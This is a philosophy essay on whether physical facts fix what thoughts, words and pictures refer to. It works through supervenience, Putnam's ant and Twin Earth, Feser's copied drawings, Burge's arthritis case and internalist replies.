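# Do Physical Facts Fix What a Representation Refers To?

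## Content, reference and what it means for facts to fix them

Intentionality is what philosophers call aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Names, maps, photographs, fears and memories are also about things. The word has no special connection with doing things on purpose, since a worry about missing a train is intentional in the same sense as an intention to catch it. Philosophers disagree over where aboutness comes from, and especially over whether the physical facts about a brain, a page or the whole world settle what the thoughts and marks in it are about.

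### Vehicle, reference and content

Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007) uses a fuel gauge as one of its everyday cases. The needle's position is about the petrol in the tank and represents the tank as a quarter full. This position is the vehicle, the physical item that carries content. Reference is the relation between a representation and the particular thing, kind or property it picks out, here the petrol. Intentional content is a wider term that covers both what a representation is about and what it represents about it, here that the tank is a quarter full.

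The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" divides in the same way, into ink, a man, and a claim about where he went. A belief about Napoleon should divide this way too, with something in the brain in place of the ink, though nobody has established what. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, mentions single neurons, the activity of neural populations and synchronised firing as candidates. The word "vehicle" lets researchers discuss such items before deciding what content, if any, they carry.

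An expression's content includes more than its reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* uses an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which the ancient Greeks believed that Hesperus rose in the evening and that Phosphorus did not, although both names refer to the planet Venus. Frege explained that the names present Venus differently, one as the star that appears in the evening and the other as the star that appears in the morning. A name can also have content but refer to nothing, as "Zeus" does. According to Speaks, most philosophers accept that two expressions with the same content must have the same reference, but that two with the same reference may differ in content. So if a physical fact made both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" refer to Venus, part of their content would still need explaining.

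The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 sought a feature that would separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics. He chose "direction towards an object", now called intentionality. Someone who loves must love something, and someone who judges must affirm or deny something. Brentano held that no physical phenomenon has this feature. Later writers often took him to mean that no physical account of the mind could explain intentionality. Crane argues in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence* that this is a misreading, because physicalism was not one of Brentano's concerns, and by "physical phenomena" he meant appearances such as colours and sounds, which on his view exist only in the mind.

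In 1957 Roderick Chisholm made an argument that does bear on physicalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* summarizes. A physical relation can hold only between things that exist, so water cannot run down a hill that does not exist. But a child can love Santa Claus, so aboutness looks unlike any physical relation. Most recent theorists have nonetheless sided with Jerry Fodor, who did not expect physicists to list aboutness among the basic properties of things. He concluded, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else" (quoted in Speaks).

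### Original and derived intentionality

The sign "%" means percent because people use it that way, and a red octagon at a junction means stop for similar reasons. In *Experience as Representation*, the philosopher Fred Dretske calls gauges, stories and pictures conventional representations, since a change in how people use or regard them can change what they represent or stop them from representing anything. Content of this kind is derived intentionality, which comes from other contentful states, such as the beliefs and purposes of the people who use the sign. Original intentionality is content that does not come from other contentful states.

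Thoughts are the usual candidates for original intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes that people could think about percentages, and about how to get through a crossroads, before they had agreed signs for either. If so, physical facts can settle what a road sign means only by settling what some people think, and the hard part of the problem concerns thought. But the encyclopedia article *Content, Mental* notes that some philosophers think certain mental states get their content from language. Dennett and Haugeland doubt that anything has original intentionality at all.

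Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine goes into an internal state they call Q. Some metal slugs also put it into Q, just as reliably and just as much by physical law. The machine could be described as a quarter-detector that sometimes mistakes slugs for quarters, or as a detector of quarters-or-slugs that has never made a mistake. According to Dennett and Haugeland, only the shared intentions of its designers, owners and users make it a quarter-detector.

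Thoughts can go wrong too, and in their case there is no owner to appeal to. For example, someone might mistake crumpled paper blowing down a street for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories separates three items here: a brain state, the paper it is aimed at (its target), and the content *cat*. Misrepresentation, representing something as what it is not, is a mismatch between target and content.

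A theory of content has to allow for such mismatches, because the possibility of error is part of what distinguishes representing a thing from merely being a sign of it. If Colleen's spots mean measles, in the way smoke means fire, then she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well. The crudest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, eliminates this difference. Martínez, who says nobody has ever held this theory, imagines a red wall and a white wall lit by a hidden red bulb that produce the same inner state in a viewer. The theory implies that the state means "red, or white and lit by a red bulb", so a viewer who takes the white wall for a red one has made no mistake.

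### Supervenience

Philosophers use the concept of supervenience to say exactly what it would mean for physical facts to settle content. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, when there can be no difference in A without some difference in B.

Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, uses a United States dollar bill as an example. The shapes on the bill supervene on the arrangement of the ink, so anyone who reproduces that arrangement reproduces the shapes. Being a dollar does not supervene on the ink, because it also depends on who printed the paper and where. A perfect counterfeit has the same ink in the same places but is not a dollar. Being a dollar does supervene on the ink and the facts about its printing taken together. The shapes supervene locally, on the bill's intrinsic properties, which are those it has regardless of what else exists or has happened. Being a dollar is relational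 and supervenes only on a much larger part of the world.

In most cases of interest, supervenience runs in one direction. Two people might share a thought while their brains differ in detail; supervenience rules out only a difference in thought without a difference in the underlying facts. It is also a weaker relation than the word "fix" suggests. As Bennett notes, a circle's area and its radius supervene on each other, but they cannot each make the other the size it is. Content must supervene on a set of facts for those facts to fix it, but even when it does, something else may explain why.

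The strength of the "can" also matters. A dualist, who thinks the mind is not physical, may agree that under the actual laws of nature, mental life cannot vary while everything physical stays the same. Physicalists mean that it could not do so under any possible circumstances, even if the laws linking mind and body had been different. The claims below use the stronger sense.

### Four claims

"Physical facts fix content" can mean at least four things.

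- (a) The intrinsic physical properties of the vehicle fix its content.
- (b) The present intrinsic physical properties of the thinker fix it.
- (c) All the physical facts about the world fix it, including the past and the laws of physics.
- (d) Physical facts fix it in a way that someone could state as a naturalistic theory, one that says in non-semantic, non-mental terms what gives a state its content.

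Claim (b) is the one that divides internalists, who accept it, from externalists, who deny it for at least some content.

Claim (a) entails (b). The vehicle of a thought is part of the thinker, so two thinkers who are alike in every intrinsic physical respect have vehicles that are alike too, and if the vehicle fixes the content, they must think the same things. (A written word is not part of its user, so for written words the base in (b) has to include the mark as well as the user.) But (b) does not entail (a). Suppose the content of a neural pattern depends on how it connects with other patterns in the same head, as some theories hold. Then the same pattern could have different contents in two differently organised brains, which would make (a) false, but two identical brains would still have the same contents, as (b) requires.

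Claim (b) entails (c) for a similar reason. Suppose two worlds match physically, and pair each thinker in one with their physical counterpart in the other. If some pair differed in content, the two would be intrinsic duplicates with different thoughts, and (b) would be false. The dollar bill shows why (c) does not entail (b), since facts about the whole world may fix what facts about one item leave open. Claim (c) also requires each thinker to match their physical counterpart in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) distinguishes a weak form of global supervenience, which requires only that physically matching worlds contain the same mental properties somewhere. That form would allow a physical copy of the actual world in which Taylor Swift and Peter Singer had exchanged mental lives, which (c) rules out.

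Claim (d) does not belong on the same scale as the first three, because it concerns what anyone could state as well as what depends on what. It entails (c), because if a physical condition gives a state its content, two cases alike in every physical respect cannot differ over whether they meet it. It entails neither (a) nor (b), because the condition might involve distant causes or remote ancestors. None of the first three claims entails (d).

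The classic case for that last point comes from Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970). Davidson held that the mental supervenes on the physical but denied that this makes it reducible by law or definition. He compared the mental with truth in a formal language. Truth in such a language depends on syntax in the sense that two sentences that match symbol for symbol are the same sentence, so they cannot differ in truth. But if the language is consistent and can express enough mathematics, truth in it cannot be defined in terms of its syntax. Alfred Tarski had proved that no predicate built from the syntax of such a language applies to all and only its true sentences.

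Davidson warned against relying too heavily on the comparison, since Tarski's result is a proof and Davidson said he could offer nothing about the mind that deserved that name. He allowed that some physical description might fit exactly the events that fall under a given mental description. If there are only finitely many such events, a long enough list would be such a description. But he denied that such a match would have the standing of a law. Much therefore depends on what counts as a theory in (d), since a catalogue of brain states and their contents, however long, would not explain why any state had the content it did. *Content, Mental* credits the philosopher Colin McGinn with a further possibility, that content is natural but its connections with the properties that natural science studies are too unsystematic, or too complicated, for people to make out.

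### Testing a claim with duplicates

A claim that content supervenes on a set of facts rules out any two cases that match in those facts but differ in content. If such a pair is possible, the facts do not fix content. Looking for such pairs can refute a theory before anyone has worked out its details. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supervenience explains, a theory that reduces beliefs to brain states implies that identical brains have identical beliefs, however the reduction works. Twin Earth, where physically identical thinkers live among different liquids, is the best-known attempt to refute that implication. Swampman, a perfect copy of a man but with no past, challenges it in a similar way, with a difference in history.

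The soft-drink machine shows how such a test works. Suppose its owners ship it to Panama. A standard vending machine cannot distinguish American quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine runs as before, but if an American quarter puts it into state Q, that now counts as a mistake. The machine and the coin are physically unchanged. Since what counts as correct has changed, what Q represents must have changed too, so the machine's intrinsic properties did not fix it.

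The owners' purposes changed between the two countries, so the result concerns derived content. A believer in original intentionality can accept it and add that Q never meant anything in its own right. Dennett and Haugeland recommend giving up the idea that human mental representations are different in this respect, in which case the result would apply to people too. The example alone does not settle which of these two views is right.

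A duplicate test has to show a difference in content, which is easy to confuse with a difference in truth. Suppose a woman believes that Napoleon died on Elba, and she has an atom-for-atom duplicate in a world where he did die there. The woman's belief is false and her duplicate's is true, but that alone is no reason to think that they believe different things. In the vending machine case, the coin is the same in both countries, so the change from correct to mistaken has to come from a difference in what the machine's state represents.

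Which claim a test threatens depends on how much it holds constant. Duplicate thinkers with different thoughts would refute (b), and with it (a), but not (c) or (d). A defender of (b) can reply that the case is impossible, that the two thinkers differ inside after all, or that their thoughts have the same content. Claim (c) is harder to attack because the duplicates have to be entire worlds, including their pasts, so any difference in content would have to come from something nonphysical.

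Comparing duplicates also cannot reveal every way in which physical facts might fail to fix content. If all the facts about a speaker left two interpretations of her words equally correct, the same would be true of her exact duplicate. The two would not differ in content, so supervenience would hold even though nothing settled which of the two things she meant.

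## Exact copies of a picture or word

The simplest account of what a picture is about looks no further than the picture. On this account a portrait shows Churchill because its lines have the shape of his face, whoever drew them and for whatever reason. This is a version of claim (a), that the intrinsic properties of a vehicle fix its content, and pictures are where that claim looks most plausible. Nobody expects the shape of the name "Churchill" to explain why it names him, since another name would have done as well. But a portrait seems to reach its sitter by likeness alone. (Strictly, likeness also depends on how Churchill looked, but the lines settle which faces they would match.)

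### Putnam's ant

Hilary Putnam opens *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant crawling over a patch of sand. By chance, its track ends up looking like a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam asks whether the ant has drawn Churchill, and expects most people to answer, after a little thought, that it has not. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it was not trying to depict anything. A cartoonist could draw a line of exactly the same shape that did depict Churchill, so the shape does not fix what the line depicts. Putnam adds that if the ant had happened to trace the letters of Churchill's name, they would not have represented him either.

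The ant's track can be called a picture of Churchill in the sense that a cloud can be called a picture of a camel, but this means only that the track looks like Churchill. In that sense, it is equally a picture of anyone else with the same features.

Putnam then extends the example to mental images. He imagines human beings on a planet without trees. A passing spaceship drops a picture of a tree, and they cannot work out what it shows. One of them forms a mental image exactly like one Putnam might have of a tree, but Putnam denies that it represents a tree. A critic could answer that trees helped cause the image, by way of the picture, so Putnam changes the story so that the "picture" is only spilled paint that happens to look like a tree. Trees then play no part in causing the image, and it no more represents a tree than the ant's track represents Churchill.

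Putnam treats words the same way. If monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random produced what looked like a perfect description of trees, the words would not refer to anything. They still would not refer if someone memorised them and recited them silently without understanding them. His argument also covers a hypnotised man who has Japanese sentences running through his head and feels that he understands them, but cannot use them or say what they mean.

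These examples show that something is missing, but not what it is. The ant has had no contact with Churchill, knows nothing about him and intends nothing, and any of these might be what matters. Putnam went on to argue for a causal condition on reference, which he then applied to brains kept alive in vats. *Brains in a Vat*, a critique of that argument, contends that his account, together with other assumptions he makes, implies that people cannot know what they mean or think, and that fixing this problem undermines his case for the causal condition. The conclusion about the ant does not depend on whether Putnam or the critique is right.

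### Twins, tigers and the trouble with resemblance

The ant's case involved no depiction, but Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern interest in causal theories of content, discussed pictures that do depict someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy. It would still be a photograph of her if it had come out badly and did not look much like her. It seems to be of Judy because she, and not her sister, played the right part in causing it. If the photographer then took Trudy in the same pose, the two prints might match in every detail and still be photographs of different women.

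Stampe also considered a portrait of Chairman Mao, who might have had a double. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) uses this case to argue against the idea that a picture represents whatever one can learn about from it. If the portrait accurately shows Mao as bald, anyone who knows of the double can learn from it that the double is bald too, even though the portrait is of Mao.

One problem with explaining depiction by resemblance is that the two relations have different logical properties. Blumson (2014), in *Resemblance and Representation*, sets out objections that Nelson Goodman made in 1968, starting from the simplest definition, on which one thing resembles another if and only if they share a property. Resemblance is then symmetric, meaning that if x resembles y, then y resembles x. The Duke of Wellington's portrait resembles him, so he resembles it, but he does not depict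 it. Everything also resembles itself, but few things depict themselves. Specifying a respect, such as colour or shape, does not help, because if the portrait shares the Duke's colouring, then he shares the portrait's.

Resemblance is also too common to explain depiction. Cars from one assembly line look very much alike but do not depict one another, and most paintings look more like other paintings than like what they show. If every predicate picks out a property, then any two things resemble each other. A raven and a writing desk, for example, share the property of being a raven or a writing desk. A stricter view of properties avoids this result but makes it hard to say what a flat, rectangular canvas has in common with the duke it depicts.

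The symmetry problem is easier to fix. A theorist could add a condition that only one side meets, such as that people use the portrait, but not the Duke, as a picture. No such condition helps with the twins, because Judy and Trudy resemble the photograph equally, whatever else is true of it. Fodor makes the same objection about thoughts. The concept *this tiger* applies to one animal, but other possible tigers could resemble that animal as closely as anyone likes. Causation is better at singling out one animal, because if one tiger left a set of prints, no other tiger left them, however similar its paws.

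Blumson still thinks that resemblance distinguishes pictures from words. He rejects the proposal that a picture is simply something that both resembles and represents its object, because the phrase "this phrase" resembles and represents itself without being a picture of itself. The claim that a picture represents its object *in virtue of* resembling it avoids this counterexample, but Blumson considers it uninformative without an account of the part resemblance plays. He looks for that account in the philosophy of language, and suggests treating depiction as similar to description, not as a natural sign like smoke. If that is right, a portrait uses likeness to do what a name does by convention, and likeness is not what gives either of them an object.

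*How Does Mind Matter?* argues, more boldly, for bringing back resemblance as what determines the content of mental states, because nothing else explains how content can matter to behaviour. Such a theory has to account for Judy and Trudy, and also for thoughts about things that have no appearance. Edward Feser, in *Cinematic representation* (2012), lists the absence of something, a point in time and a conditional statement among the things people can represent without any likeness.

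### The copied drawing

Feser also discusses a scene in the film *Arachnophobia* in which a man thinks he sees a huge spider on his bedroom wall, but it turns out to be the shadow of a clothes hanger. The early shots seem to show a spider. In this story they represent what the man thinks he sees, but in a different film the same frames could represent an actual spider on a wall. The same image can therefore represent either a thing or someone's representation of that thing.

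Feser had built an argument on this possibility in his *Philosophy of Mind* (2005), in a passage that Victor Reppert reproduced in *Ed Feser on the Argument from Intentionality* (2006). It begins with three drawings, which I call R, R′ and R″, the labels that the philosopher Bill Vallicella uses in his own version of the argument.

- A woman draws her mother. The result, R, is a drawing of the mother.
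- Someone looking over her shoulder admires the work and makes an exact copy, R′, to see whether they can do as well. This person neither knows nor cares whom R shows. According to Feser, R′ is a drawing of a drawing.
- A third person copies R′ in the same spirit. The result, R″, is a drawing of a drawing of a drawing, and the series can go on for ever.

The lines and ink are the same on every sheet, so they do not determine whether a given sheet shows the mother or another sheet. Feser says the same of words, since someone who writes "cat" may mean the animal or the word. He also says it of any representation that the brain might encode in patterns of firing. But when the woman thinks about her mother, her thought has a definite object, which is her mother and not a picture. Feser infers that the thought cannot be entirely material.

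The blog post *The Irreducibility of Intentionality* quotes Vallicella's version in full before criticising it. Vallicella adds a brother who repeats the word "cat" only to mimic him, then replaces the brother with a parrot, since nobody will think the parrot is referring to cats. He sums up the argument as follows:

1. All thoughts have determinate objects.
2. No purely material representation has a determinate object.
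3. Therefore, no thought is a purely material representation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Premise 1 is stronger than Feser needs. He says only that people *sometimes* think determinately about a particular thing, which would be enough to show that some thoughts are not purely material. Some philosophers reject even this weaker claim, including those who hold that nothing settles exactly what anyone is thinking about. But most of the debate about the copies concerns premise 2.

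### From the ink to everything physical

R and R′ are intrinsic duplicates. If one is of a woman and the other is of a drawing, then a drawing's intrinsic properties do not fix its object. Some people will doubt this difference, since a photocopy of a passport photograph still shows the passport holder. But claim (a) faces a problem even without it, because the ant's track and the cartoonist's line are also duplicates.

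Premise 2 requires much more than the failure of claim (a). The drawings differ in their causal history and in what their makers were trying to do. Light from the mother's face guided the hand that drew R, while light from R guided the hand that drew R′. These differences are relations between the drawings and other things, and nothing in the example shows that the relations are not physical. Vallicella imagines handing someone the two drawings and says that no inspection would reveal which was the original. Inspection would also fail to distinguish the dollar bill from its perfect counterfeit, but their different origins are ordinary physical facts.

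Blue Devil Knight, a commenter on Reppert's post, agreed that resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation, but denied that representation is unnatural just because we can't find content in a thing's intrinsic properties. He wrote that neuroscientists try to learn what a neuron represents by presenting different stimuli and recording how its firing varies with what is in front of the animal, not by examining the brain alone. He thought this correlation was only a beginning, since it does not yet allow for misrepresentation.

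### The interpreter and the interpreter's thoughts

*The Irreducibility of Intentionality* offers a different reply. It accepts that nobody could tell from the sheet of paper alone what a picture represents, but argues that Vallicella leaves out the subject. On its account, a picture represents an object *to someone*, so the relation includes a subject as well as the picture and the object. R makes the daughter think of her mother, and so does R′, because it looks exactly the same. Both therefore represent the mother to her, though they may not do so to a stranger. The parrot's "cat" likewise makes any English speaker think of cats.

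The three-place relation describes well what pictures do for people who look at them, but it does not explain why a photograph is of one person rather than another. A friend who has met only Trudy will think of Trudy on seeing Judy's photograph. The writer can say that the photograph represents Trudy to this friend, but it is still a photograph of Judy.

The more serious problem is that the subject must already be able to think about the object. The post says that representation needs a "suitably prepared mind", and the daughter's preparation includes being able to think about her mother. Putnam had raised the same difficulty about intention, since nobody can intend a line to stand for Churchill without being able to think of Churchill. Feser (2022) makes a similar point about words, whose content is derived. People can set up a convention for "dog" only because their thoughts are already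 connected with dogs. If a thought also needed an interpreter, that interpreter's thoughts would need another, without end. If thoughts need no interpreter, the three-place account does not apply to them, and what fixes their objects is still unexplained.

The post argues separately that a pattern of firing in the brain cannot have an exact but distinct copy, because a second set of neurons that matched the first would have the same inputs and outputs and would only add to its effect. But this counts a pattern's connections as part of the pattern. Vallicella could imagine copying the firing alone and wiring it up differently, or copying the whole brain into another head. If the connections are what matter, then the pattern's content depends on more than its own make-up, which is all that the example of the drawings could show.

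### Causal links and the choice among causes

Jim Lippard, another commenter on Reppert's post, tried to explain how the interpreter's thoughts come to be about particular things. On his account, an image of his mother stimulates certain neurons because it looks like her, and those neurons are associated with her because he has seen her and has memories of her. This past contact would distinguish his mother from a stranger who looked just like her. The account also needs no further interpreter, provided that "associated with" means some causal relation and not simply "about".

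That proviso is difficult to fill in. The mother is a cause of R′ as well as of R, since without her there would have been no drawing to copy. R also has many other causes, including the pattern of light on the artist's retina. So saying that a picture or a thought is about its cause does not identify what it is about. Putnam made this point in *Renewing Philosophy*, where he observed that his use of the word "cat" has causal connections with cats but also with the behaviour of Anglo-Saxon tribes. Vallicella uses the passage against causal replies to his own argument.

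*The Indeterminacy of the Physical*, from the same blog as the three-place reply, answers with the example of a robot that has a camera, a computer and a mechanical arm. When asked, it points to a particular object on the table in front of it, such as a book. A second robot sits at the next table, which holds an identical set of objects. The data in the two computers may therefore match bit for bit, but each robot points to the book on its own table. If someone clears the first table, only the first robot loses its representations. The robot's pointing has many causes, including the behaviour of the people who built it, but its arm follows the book when the book moves, whatever happens to the other objects. The writer asks what greater determinacy anyone could want.

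In the example, two identical vehicles have different objects by purely physical means, and the arm goes to the book itself, not to the image in the camera. But the robot may not represent the book in the way a thought does. Its makers set up the connection for their own purposes, so a critic can call its content derived, like that of the soft-drink machine. A photograph of the book might also set the arm moving, and a defender of the example would then have to explain why this was a mistake and not a success at pointing to books or photographs of books.

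### What premise 2 still needs

A defender of the argument therefore has to show that no physical relation, however complicated, singles out the mother as the object of her daughter's thought. Objecting to causal accounts one at a time will not show this, since the next account might succeed. Feser (2011) offers a more general argument, taken from Putnam. When people name the cause of an event, they distinguish it from background conditions, and in Putnam's view their interests determine how they do so. If so, a theory on which a thought is about *the* cause of some inner state assumes minds with interests, and therefore assumes the aboutness it was supposed to explain.

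This is a good objection to theories that rely on the everyday notion of "the cause", but it does not apply to every physical relation. For example, whether the robot's arm would follow the book if someone moved it does not depend on anyone's interests. A defender of the objection would need to argue that relations like this one always leave several possible referents, or that choosing between them always depends on interests. James Ross's argument for the immateriality of the intellect, which Feser (2013) defends in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, rests instead on whether physical facts settle which rule a thinker is following.

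The defender also has to explain how being immaterial would help a thought refer to something. Putnam's story of the planet without trees does not depend on what mental images are made of. Two immaterial images could match exactly, even if one belonged to someone who knew trees and the other to someone who had only seen spilled paint. If what a physical image is made of does not give it an object, it is hard to see why being made of something else would. Someone who concludes that the daughter's thought is immaterial still has to explain what makes it a thought about her mother rather than about a drawing of her mother, and why nothing physical could do the same job.

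## Identical thinkers in different surroundings

The woman who drew her mother and the person who copied the drawing produced matching sheets of paper, but she had her mother in mind and the copyist had a drawing in mind. A physicalist can suppose that their brains differed accordingly. So someone who gives up claim (a) can still hold claim (b), that a thinker's present intrinsic physical properties fix what the thinker's words and thoughts are about. Testing (b) requires comparing physically identical thinkers in different surroundings.

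### Twin Earth

In 1975 Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth. Its people speak what sounds like English, and a clear liquid that they call "water" fills their lakes and quenches their thirst. But this liquid is a compound other than H2O, with a long formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures it looks and tastes just like water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves after analysing a sample.

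Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the two liquids. Oscar lives on Earth, and his twin on Twin Earth matches him in appearance, feelings and inner speech. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" already applied to H2O, and his twin's to XYZ, although their scientists would need about fifty more years to discover the difference. Put as an argument against (b), the case runs as follows:

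1. Oscar and his twin have the same intrinsic physical properties.
2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and not to XYZ.
3. His twin's word "water" applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
4. Therefore, a speaker's intrinsic physical properties do not fix what the speaker's words refer to.

Premise 1 is false as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* points out that the human body is about 60 per cent water, so Oscar contains H2O and his twin does not. Using a different substance avoids this problem. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, recommends a version by the philosopher Tyler Burge in which aluminium is replaced on Twin Earth by a metal that looks the same but has a different structure. Putnam also gave an example with metals, in which aluminium and molybdenum have swapped names and kitchen uses, and only a metallurgist could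 tell the difference. Most writers still use the water example and ask readers to ignore the difference between the twins' bodies.

Putnam supports the other two premises with an account of how people introduce such words. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, unless the glass holds something else, such as gin. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a great deal of research, but in Putnam's view the researchers are discovering what the word applied to all along. Since the glasses on Earth held H2O, "water" on Earth never applied to XYZ.

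Eddy Zemach objected early on that pointing could not have singled out H2O before anyone knew chemistry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, he thought Putnam had merely stipulated that "water" meant in 1750 what it means now. The phrase "same liquid" is the difficulty, because XYZ is the same as water in taste and use but not in structure, and something has to make structure decide whether two liquids are the same. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam cannot support his verdict about Twin Earth without the idea that substances have hidden essences, an idea he later tried to avoid.

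Another of Putnam's cases avoids this difficulty. He said he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of each was the same, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. But his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the difference and he relied on them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. If the two words were swapped on Twin Earth, his exact duplicate there would refer to beeches when he said "elm". Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

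### From words to beliefs

An internalist could accept all this but say that it concerns only public words, and that perhaps Oscar and his twin have the same thoughts and express them in different languages. Burge and Colin McGinn soon argued that the twins' beliefs differ as well. Dierig sets out two reasons Burge gave. The twin has never had contact with water, or with anyone who has a word for it, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. And if the twin's beliefs were about water, a great many of them would be false while Oscar's matching beliefs would be true, even though both men acquired their beliefs in the same way and act on them with equal success.

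Dierig rejects both reasons. Burge does not support the first with a theory of how people acquire concepts, and the second depends on the assumption that a belief has to be true to be useful. Suppose Oscar believes that there is water within a kilometre, but the liquid there is XYZ. His belief is false but still useful, because it leads him to something he can drink.

Dierig argues from translation instead. A foreign speaker who sincerely accepts a sentence that translates as "It is raining" believes that it is raining. The twin accepts "There is water within one kilometre", which is true in his language because there is XYZ nearby. The same-sounding English sentence is false of his surroundings, since XYZ is not water. Translation has to preserve truth, so the English sentence does not translate the twin's, and his accepting his own sentence gives no reason to think he has a belief about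 water. An internalist could reply that both men have both beliefs, one about water and one about its Twin Earth counterpart. Dierig answers that the principle behind this reply would also give Putnam a belief about beeches for every belief he had about elms.

The argument assumes there is one right way to translate the twin's words. But in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) says he would translate "water" as "water", and whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. *‘Water’ and ‘Water’* raises the related doubt that Putnam's original argument works only with controversial assumptions about when two people are using the same word.

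Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, had already given a case that involves no strange substances. Later writers, including Segal in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, call the patient in this case Alf. Alf has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He correctly thinks that he has had it for years and that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and Alf accepts the correction.

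Burge next asks the reader to imagine that Alf's life had been physically the same from birth until he reports his fear. He has the same diseases and sensations, and he hears and utters the same sounds. But in this version doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in Alf's thigh. Burge argues that this second Alf has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither he nor anyone around him has a word that means it. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about a wider class of ailments, which philosophers have named tharthritis.

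This case is about belief from the start. In the report "Alf believes that he has arthritis in his thigh", the word "arthritis" helps to specify how Alf thinks of his ailment as well as which ailment he has in mind. Replacing it with "an inflammation of the joints" could make the report false. So if the second Alf's belief can't be reported with "arthritis", or even with another word that applies to the same ailments, its content must be different. The two Alfs also have the same thing wrong with the same thigh, so one belief can be false and the other true only if they believe different things. Burge says that an artefact word, a colour adjective or an action verb would have done as well, so the result does not depend on hidden structure. It still requires reading Alf's mistake literally, and Dierig, who is an externalist, sets the case aside because so many philosophers doubt that reading.

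### Brains in vats and the unknowing traveller

Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* contains his best-known variation on Twin Earth, in which brains have always lived in a vat of nutrients, connected to a computer that gives them the experiences of an ordinary life. One of these brains might match the brain of a person looking at a tree and "say" to itself that there is a tree ahead. In Putnam's view, its word "tree" does not refer to trees, because it has never had any contact with them. At most, the word refers to trees in the simulated imagery, or to whatever in the computer produces them. Its words "brain in a vat" do not refer to brains in vats either, so it cannot use them to think the truth about its own situation. Putnam concluded that the hypothesis that we have always been such brains refutes itself. Burge similarly warned that a sceptic who describes circumstances in which our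 present beliefs would be false has not shown that we would still hold those beliefs there.

As evidence against (b), this case has a weakness that Twin Earth lacks. The vat holds a copy of a brain, not of a whole person, so a defender of (b) could say that the thinker is the whole person and that the two were never duplicates. The case also depends on the brains having always been in the vat, because a brain removed from its skull last night would presumably still be thinking about trees this morning, even with only a computer around it.

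Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. The next day he looks at a lake of XYZ and calls it water. Burge holds that the contents of Oscar's thoughts would not usually change at once after such a move, so Oscar is mistaken. A native of Twin Earth who stood beside him and was intrinsically identical to him would say the same thing and be right. Both men are looking at the same lake, so the difference between them must come from their pasts. If Oscar stays for years, externalists expect his thoughts to gradually become about XYZ. A thinker's "surroundings" in these arguments must therefore include his history. Swampman is a separate test because he has no history.

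Paul Boghossian used such a traveller to argue against externalism. The traveller's thoughts come to be about something different, but he notices no change and cannot tell by reflection whether he is thinking about water or XYZ. Yet people seem to know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. Burge replied that when the traveller thinks "I am thinking that this is water", this thought includes the thought it reports. Whatever determines the content of one also determines the content of the other, so the two always match. On this view, a person can know what he is thinking without being able to distinguish it from everything he might have been thinking. Boghossian's conclusion also requires that people can always tell when their thoughts differ, which an externalist has no reason to grant.

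Michael McKinsey raised a different problem. If Oscar knows by reflection that he is thinking about water, and such thoughts require water in his environment, he could work out that his environment contains water without investigating it. Sarah Sawyer and Bill Brewer accept that he could. Most externalists say instead that someone could acquire the concept without having encountered the substance, such as by listening to others theorise about it. That is plausible, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the more ways there are to think about things one has never encountered, the less clear it is what externalists mean by saying that content depends on the environment.

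### Denying that the twins differ

The most direct defence of (b) is that the twins think the same thing. On Segal's view, Oscar and his twin share a concept of watery stuff that covers both H2O and XYZ. If so, premise 2 is false of Oscar in 1750, when nobody had drawn the distinction that was supposed to exclude XYZ. Segal and Boghossian also appeal to Dry Earth, where our duplicates are under a lasting illusion that a clear liquid fills the lakes and runs from the taps, so their word "water" has no substance to name. Externalists must say either that these people have no thought where they seem to have one, or that their concept doesn't depend on a sample. If they choose the second option, it is fair to ask why Oscar's concept should depend on one.

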